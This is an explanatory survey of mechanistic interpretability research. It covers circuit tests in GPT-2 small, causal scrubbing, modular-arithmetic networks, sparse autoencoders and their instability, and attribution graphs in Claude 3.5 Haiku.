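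The finished account differs from the simple procedure of dropping the repeated name in a way that nobody could have predicted from the procedure alone. The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name occurred twice and where it first occurred, and position matters more. Wang and colleagues showed this by patching in activations from altered sentences. With both kinds of information intact, the logit gap was 3.55. Reversing the information about the name reduced the gap to 1.77, so "Mary" still had the higher logit, while reversing the information about position reduced it to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit.

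### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues then asked how well 26 heads accounted for the behaviour. They wrote F(M) for the whole model's average logit gap, and F(C) for the gap that remained after they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit C with averages.

Faithfulness, in the narrow numerical sense, is how close the two are:

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46.

The difference is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. This test rules out a circuit that lacks an essential component, but not one that lacks only a backup component. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the model, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. The researchers had missed these heads until then because they do little while the name movers are working.

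Completeness deals with spares. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the model without K:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who has found only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. But removing that whole circuit from the model shows that the explanation is incomplete, because the model can still do the task when nothing is left of the proposed explanation.

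Minimality rules out passengers. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well makes a real difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large.

The set K is necessary because some heads can substitute for others. Removing one of two interchangeable heads may change nothing, but removing it when the other is already missing will show its effect. For example, with two of the duplicate token heads already missing, removing the third lowered the logit gap from 1.05 to 0.60, a drop equal to 13% of the model's original gap. One of the backup name movers passed with a difference of only 0.04, about 1% of the original gap.

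The circuit did less well on completeness. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could try only a sample. Random subsets and whole types of head gave small discrepancies. But when they searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time, they found subsets with discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap. These subsets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers couldn't say what was missing from the circuit.

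"Interpretability in the Wild" also compared its circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which had no backup or negative name movers. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which was better than the full circuit's. This may be because its omissions partly cancel out, since backup name movers push the model towards the right answer and negative name movers push it away. Removing random subsets of heads easily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the deliberate search found similarly bad cases for both circuits.

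In all of these tests, Wang and colleagues left the model's MLPs running. MLPs are the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention layers. When they removed every MLP except the first, the logit gap fell to −1.1, so the wrong name had a higher logit than the right one. The circuit therefore can't do the task without a large part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the explanation could predict the model's mistakes. If the model relies on repetition, it should struggle when both names occur twice, as when a sentence about Mary being tired comes between the two halves of the original. In such passages, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the explanation, although they concede that someone could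 have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. The result also shows a gap in the explanation, because the simple procedure drops both names when each occurs twice and has no answer left, but the model still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time.

### Scrubbing away what shouldn't matter

The three tests show whether a researcher has found the right heads, but not whether the researcher has correctly interpreted what those heads do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, also offers a test of the interpretation.

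Suppose someone claims that a certain head only signals whether the first or the second name in a sentence is repeated. Its output for "Mary and John … John" should then be interchangeable with its output for any other sentence that repeats the second name, whatever the names are. If the claim is that a head doesn't matter, its output for any sentence should be interchangeable with its output for any other. Causal scrubbing makes every swap that the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the model's output and draws a new random example at each point, so a single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, these swaps should leave the model's performance unchanged.

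Chan and colleagues replace activations with real ones from other inputs because even averages can put the network into states it never normally reaches. For instance, if a head always outputs either +1 or −1, its average may be 0, which later layers have never received. A drop in performance might then come from the strange value rather than from the lost information.

They express the result as the share of performance recovered:

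(loss at chance − loss after scrubbing) / (loss at chance − normal loss),

where loss measures how bad the predictions are. One of their subjects was a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They had a detailed account of which heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal and which check that none closes too early. Two partial versions recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the full version 72%. The score fell as the account became more specific, because a specific claim allows more swaps and so has more chances to be wrong.

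Chan and colleagues also tested the standard account of induction heads, which many researchers had considered settled. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. If "B" followed "A" earlier, they raise the score of "B" after the next "A". On text where this was likely to help, the standard account recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding pathways to the account and letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

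A high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score higher by leaving out part of the mechanism. For example, the negative name movers lower the model's score for the right answer, so an account that ignores them may seem to explain more of the model's success than it does.

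It is also unclear how high a score has to be. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the method's main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability work within months. In his view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and the method didn't catch on partly because it makes people's explanations look bad. In another comment, a member of the team regretted assuming they knew how to interpret figures such as 20% or 50%, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with some further task. Someone else replied to Shlegeris more favourably, citing a toy model of arithmetic whose explanation had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

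### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues came closer to explaining a whole network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) than anyone had with GPT-2 small. Their transformer, which has one attention layer and one MLP, adds numbers modulo 113. Counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.

The network in effect places the numbers around a circle. It turns each number a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency, that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding b then amounts to rotating by a further angle wb. The attention and MLP layers work out where this ends up, using identities from school trigonometry:

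cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One circle would be enough in principle but would leave almost no margin for error. For any frequency, some wrong answer lies 1/113 of a turn from the right one, so it scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The near misses differ between frequencies, so the waves reinforce each other only at the right answer.

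Nanda and colleagues found regular waves throughout the weights and activations, at the same few frequencies. They showed that particular directions in the MLP's activations carry the cosines and sines of a + b, with a fit of 93% to 98%. They then replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency. With five fitted weights, this sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the more than 1.4 million logits across all possible inputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

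When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's real output with the five cosines, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. This improvement is slightly awkward because, strictly speaking, an explanation that outperforms the model does not match it exactly. But the formula describes the network without its imperfections, as textbook physics describes a pendulum without friction, and most people would count that in its favour.

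The account also helped explain how training produced the network. Such networks memorise their training examples early and then, after thousands more rounds, suddenly start to get new examples right. Researchers call this grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each stage. The circular method had been growing gradually long before the sudden improvement, which came as training removed what the network had memorised.

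All of this seemed to settle how transformers do modular addition until Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks sometimes use another method. They called the method above the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. By another identity, the midpoint is at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

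The direction of the midpoint between a and b on the circle depends on their sum, so the network can work out the answer from it. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. If they are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is nearly useless, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies. The Clock and Pizza methods can give the same answers, but a Pizza network's confidence varies with a − b.

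Seemingly minor choices in training determine which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that simple networks without attention use every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113, while transformers use far fewer. The explanation by Nanda and colleagues remains good for the networks they studied, but it does not explain how neural networks in general add, although the claim in *Zoom In* about similar circuits might have led people to hope it would.

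Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime p, but their internals at first looked much messier, with waves at every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the method of analysis. Modulo p, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number g, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents (gˣ × gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ). Modulo 7 with g = 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the network had looked uninterpretable because researchers were describing it in the wrong terms.

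### Scores, searches and benchmarks

Researchers can't check an explanation of a language model against every possible input or compare it with a known formula, so they depend more on scores. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argued that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations, which made it hard to tell whether the field was making progress.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the measured faithfulness of published circuits changed a great deal with details of the ablation. These included whether the researchers replaced activations with averages or with values from another input, and whether they removed whole components or only the connections between them. In the circuit for Mary and John, for example, the averages that Wang and colleagues used for the ablated heads still contained information about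 where the names were. The task would be harder for a circuit that had to compute those positions itself. A faithfulness score such as 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the ablation method.

Automated searches depend on the same choices. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It tries removing each of a model's connections in turn, from the output back to the input, and leaves a connection out if removing it changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold. For a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

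ACDC thus looks for a small set of connections that preserves the output, but it doesn't assign them any meaning. Assigning meaning was most of the work in the account of Mary and John. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post on causal scrubbing, one of ACDC's developers described ACDC as a way to form a hypothesis and causal scrubbing as a way to test one. By the standard of *Zoom In*, ACDC's output is a list of parts that still need explaining.

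Circuits found by hand may also include unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned the usual criteria into formal statistical tests and applied them to published circuits. In two of these circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to make such results comparable with *MIB*, a benchmark that covers four tasks and five models. One part ranks methods for finding circuits. Each method has to find circuits of various sizes for the same tasks, under the same ablation, and the benchmark averages over the sizes so that nobody can choose the size that favours their method. It also gives separate scores for how well a circuit does the task and how closely it matches the model. Both scores are useful because a circuit can do the task better than the model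 while matching it poorly. Wang and colleagues' circuit did this without its negative name movers, with a logit gap of 4.07 against the whole model's 3.56. The best methods in this part of the benchmark estimated the importance of connections from gradients or trained a mask to select them, and like ACDC, they find parts without interpreting them.

### Building a model to be explained

If ordinary networks are too tangled to meet the original standard, researchers could train less tangled ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which limits how widely a circuit can spread.

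They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in an early layer responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed only the circuit.

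Another circuit keeps track of how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the opening brackets in the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long stretch of other text would dilute the average, and used this to make the model miscount. Unlike the mistake with Mary's repeated name, this one would be hard to predict without knowing the mechanism.

These sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and simplicity, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their explanations also apply to models that nobody would otherwise use. To explain ordinary models, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with connections that translate the activations of one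 into those of the other. So far they have only preliminary results, on small models and simple tasks.

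## Does naming a model's features explain what it computes?

An attention head is a fairly large part, and the same head may do quite different jobs on other text. Olah and colleagues had wanted to build circuits from smaller parts that each had a meaning, such as curve detectors. This works when each neuron has a single meaning, but most neurons in language models have several. From 2023, many researchers instead trained a second network to break activations down into features, and judged the result largely by whether a person could name what each feature responded to.

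### More features than neurons

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Saying that this neuron was active would explain very little about why the model produced a particular output.

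One suspected cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a network representing more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. Because there are more directions than neurons, the directions must overlap.

Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this works. Suppose the activations can be negative, as they can at many points in a transformer, and the network uses these directions:

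- Arabic text: (1, 0)
- DNA sequences: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Legal language: (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions can be drawn as three arrows, 120 degrees apart. Each direction has a single meaning, but neither neuron does. The first neuron goes up for Arabic and down for the other two, and the second goes up for DNA and down for legal language. DNA at strength 4 gives the activations 4 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (−2, 3.46). We can recover a feature's strength by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. For DNA this gives 1 + 3 = 4, the original strength. For Arabic it gives −2 and for legal language 1 − 3 = −2, so both become zero.

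The procedure gives wrong readings when two features are active at once. Arabic and DNA, both at strength 4, add up to (2, 3.46), and the procedure reads each as 2 instead of 4. This does little harm if the two rarely occur together, so superposition is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive most of the time.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word correctly but must guess among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model must always guess between two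 words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. They stopped trying to change the model and instead tried to untangle its activations after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes the activations x and computes how active each feature is:

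f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the constants b and c. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the feature activations fᵢ and the dictionary's directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts everything, including the directions, to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the features, weighted by λ. All the directions have length 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by pairing very small activations with very long directions.

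In the two-neuron example, suppose the dictionary already holds the three directions, b and c are zero, and x is (−2, 3.46). Feature activations of (0, 4, 0) rebuild x exactly, so with λ = 0.4 the loss is 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Lowering the DNA feature to 3.8 introduces an error of 0.2 but reduces the loss to 0.04 + 1.52 = 1.56. The best value is 4 − λ/2, so this SAE always slightly understates its features. With a larger λ, it uses fewer features and rebuilds the activations less accurately.

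The loss has no term for meaning, and none for what the model does with the activations. Researchers have to check both afterwards.

### One nameable thing

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations from a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the one they studied most closely had 4,096. They hoped the features would be monosemantic, meaning that each responded to one thing a person could name.

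One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. They make up 98% of the tokens on which it is strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. The feature also misses some Arabic, including several cases of the prefix "al-", to which another feature responds. No neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron most similar to the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

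Bricken and colleagues say they chose this feature because it was easy to analyse. To assess more typical features, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He considered how confidently he could say what a unit responded to, how well its activations fitted that explanation, and whether its effect on the output made sense. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations. Across 412 samples from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he couldn't even form a hypothesis, while the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

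That gap is large, and blinding makes it hard to attribute to wishful thinking. But it rests on the judgement of one person, who was also an author. The team had also excluded 460 features, about 11% of the dictionary, that were never or almost never active.

Rating features by hand is far too slow for millions of them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had already automated the job in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, using GPT-4 to study the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

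1. Collect passages of text and record how active the neuron is on each token.
2. Show some of them to GPT-4, which writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and other passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

Of 307,200 neurons, slightly more than 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300. Most scored poorly.

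Bricken and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's own model, in the same way, but tested its descriptions on passages from the whole range of activations. Bills and colleagues had used a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated a neuron most. An SAE feature is inactive on most random text, so a vague description would do well on such a mixture merely by separating "strongly on" from "off". Even on the wider range of passages, Claude's predictions were considerably better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to guess which tokens a unit made more likely, with 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

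A high score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not whether the rest of the model uses the feature. Probes had the same limitation. A harder test would replace the real activations with the ones the descriptions predict and check whether the model still worked. Bricken and colleagues considered this test, but estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

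Steering comes closer to testing how the model uses a feature. The researcher sets the feature to a high value and lets the model write. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and set the Arabic feature to its highest observed value. The output changed to Arabic, matching the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues (2024) steered a far larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

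This is a causal result, but the model never reaches ten times the feature's maximum activation on its own. The experiment therefore shows what a direction can do to the output when researchers amplify it far beyond its normal range, not what the feature contributes to an ordinary sentence about San Francisco. Ablation is a better test of that contribution. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script.

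They also measured how much of the layer their dictionary accounted for. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss 21% as much as deleting the layer's output did, so the features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. The dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These figures don't depend on the features' names, and nobody had measured how much of the layer the names explained.

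### Which features are the real ones?

If networks are built from a definite set of features, a good method should keep finding the same set. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description, but they thought finding similar features in a second transformer counted in the features' favour. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other transformer was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

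However, the set changes with the size of the dictionary. One feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

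Bricken and colleagues saw little problem with features splitting as a dictionary grows. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, many of them very similar, and that a smaller dictionary usefully summarizes that set. On this view, choosing the size of a dictionary is like choosing the scale of a map. That is reasonable for splits like the base64 ones, where the researchers learned something from the finer features, but less so if the coarse feature stops being accurate when the finer ones appear.

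*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes feature absorption. Suppose one feature responds to words starting with L and another to the word "lion". The first may be inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L, so its real meaning becomes "starts with L, except for lion".

This happens because the loss penalises total activation. Let "starts with L" be the direction (1, 0), and let everything else about lions be (0, 1). The word "lion" is then (1, 1), and using both features to rebuild it takes a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. If the SAE tilts the lion feature to (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can rebuild (1, 1) with an activation of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours the tilt. The label "starts with L" would still look right in nearly every example, but someone who relied on that feature to detect words starting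 with L would miss "lion".

Even with the dictionary's size fixed, the features depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

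Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Shared features tended to have better descriptions, but many unshared ones were easy to describe too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it could be used to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE involved characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. So a feature can meet the standard of having one clear name and still be absent when someone repeats the procedure.

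SAEs trained with the penalty described above were more stable than those using TopK, a newer design that keeps only the k most active features. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older kind, had found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, which is evidence against the idea that dictionaries approach one ideal set of features as they grow. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up activation space, but that researchers shouldn't treat its features as the complete list that the model uses.

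Leask and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise the two main experiments. In one, the researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that about a third of them carried information that the smaller one lacked. In the other, they trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's dictionary and found that features of large SAEs break down into simpler ones, such as a feature for Einstein that broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

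Lin and Liu argue that if no basic set of features exists, nobody is justified in attributing a behaviour to an individual feature. That seems too strong, because removing the Arabic feature's direction damages the model's Arabic whether or not the direction belongs to a basic set. But without such a set, researchers can't say that the feature is a natural part of the model's computation.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the best reply so far to the instability results. It estimates how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE, across several models, layers and SAE designs. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, but groups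 of them reflected the same low-dimensional regions of activation space across SAEs.

Two people describing positions on a flat sheet of paper may draw their axes at different angles, so that no axis of one matches an axis of the other, though both are describing the same sheet. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case of this kind, with known features that each spanned several dimensions. Sparse autoencoders recovered the right subspace each time but divided it up differently.

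Some features of language models seem to have more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that several models place the days of the week around a circle, much as the network that did modular addition placed its numbers. An SAE has only straight directions, so it needs several to cover a circle, and many different sets would do. Paulo and Belrose suggest this as one reason why SAEs with different starting points might learn different features. The resulting list would include a feature that responds most to Monday, another that responds most to Thursday and Friday, and so on, all with sensible names. It would not show that the days form a cycle, which a model could use to work out what comes three days after Friday.

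### Names for a random network

Researchers cast doubt on saliency maps when they randomised a network's weights and found that some of the maps stayed the same. The equivalent test for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to fit it to an untrained network's activations.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of their model's weight matrices and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the shuffled model's activations. The SAE found many features for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". The researchers couldn't make sense of the other features, which responded to what looked like arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

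In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both trained and random versions of Pythia models of several sizes, then used an automated procedure to describe and score the features. The scores were similar for the trained and random models.

These findings can be reconciled. A feature for the token "nature" has a clear name, and a description of it will predict its activations very well. A random network can have the same feature, because different tokens still produce different activations there. Somebody browsing the features could see that the random network's were dull, but dull features can score as highly for predictability as interesting ones. A high average score is therefore evidence that SAEs have found something the model learned only if the same score for a random network is much lower. The random-network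 result doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

Bricken and colleagues had a partial answer to this problem. An SAE sees only the activations, not what the later part of the model does with them. If a feature that responds to Arabic script also raises the probability of Arabic script, the text alone can't account for the match. That argument relies on the feature's effects, though, which a name based on its inputs doesn't cover. (SAEs have had a separate problem with usefulness, because simple baselines have matched or beaten them on several practical tasks.)

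### From names to computation

By 2025 some of the same researchers at Anthropic had moved on to tracing how features produce one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced the SAE with a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input from the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

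Substituting the transcoder for all of a model's MLPs gives what they call a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The prompts excluded those on which the original was more than 80% confident, which would have been easier to match.)

A replacement that disagrees with the original half of the time would be a poor guide to it. For each prompt that they study, the researchers therefore build a local version:

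1. Run the original model on the prompt and record where each of its attention heads attends.
2. Run the transcoder on the original model's activations, and record the difference between its output and the real MLP output at every layer and position.
3. Add these differences back as error terms, and fix the attention patterns at their recorded values.

If an MLP outputs 5.0 at some point and the features add up to 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The local version matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but only because the researchers have added the missing amount. The error terms have no interpretation and no causes within the account.

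With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1 to the feature it feeds. The attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps only the most influential part. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

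*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state as Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that doesn't go through Texas.

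Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

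A feature labelled "Texas" might be active simply because people associate Dallas with Texas, so the label alone doesn't show how the model uses the feature. The swap shows that the model uses the state to find the capital, and the account predicted a specific new answer. Wang and colleagues had this kind of evidence for their circuit, but here the parts also have meanings.

### How often it works

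Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is rough and subjective, but few research groups publish one. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders try the method on models with public weights.

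Fixing the attention patterns causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part and which induction heads had already explained. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John would presumably have the same gap, because the circuit for that sentence mostly directs attention to the right name.

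Error terms can also dominate a graph. In one case, the model refused a request for malicious software that was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder's training data contained few prompts of this kind, but unusual prompts are often the ones people most want explained.

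The replacement may also compute things differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the local replacement and making the corresponding changes in the real model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Some of the agreement in their tests is automatic, because they hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which forces effects before that layer to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's actual output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

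Making the graphs easier to read may make them less accurate. Paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into the first layer. The separate transcoders also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph omits. The cross-layer graph is much simpler to follow, but it misrepresents the original model's computation if that model builds up the signal in the way the separate transcoders show.

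Feature splitting also persists. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they would have labelled "say 'during'" was active on only some of the prompts. Grouping features by hand gets around this for a single prompt, but makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanism is at work in the next one.

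Addition gave researchers a rare chance to check their feature labels, because they could run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph computes the approximate size of the answer and another computes that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Combining the two gives 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

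The researchers had mislabelled many of these features when they had only examples of text to go by. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit the examples, but 7 + 8 also ends in 5, and the feature doesn't respond to it. The wrong label describes the result of the calculation rather than a step towards it.

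## What if several different explanations pass the same tests?

Researchers could tell which label was right for the addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku only because they could run every sum. For most behaviours, nobody can run every input. Even if researchers could, two explanations may predict the same outputs but describe different processes inside the network.

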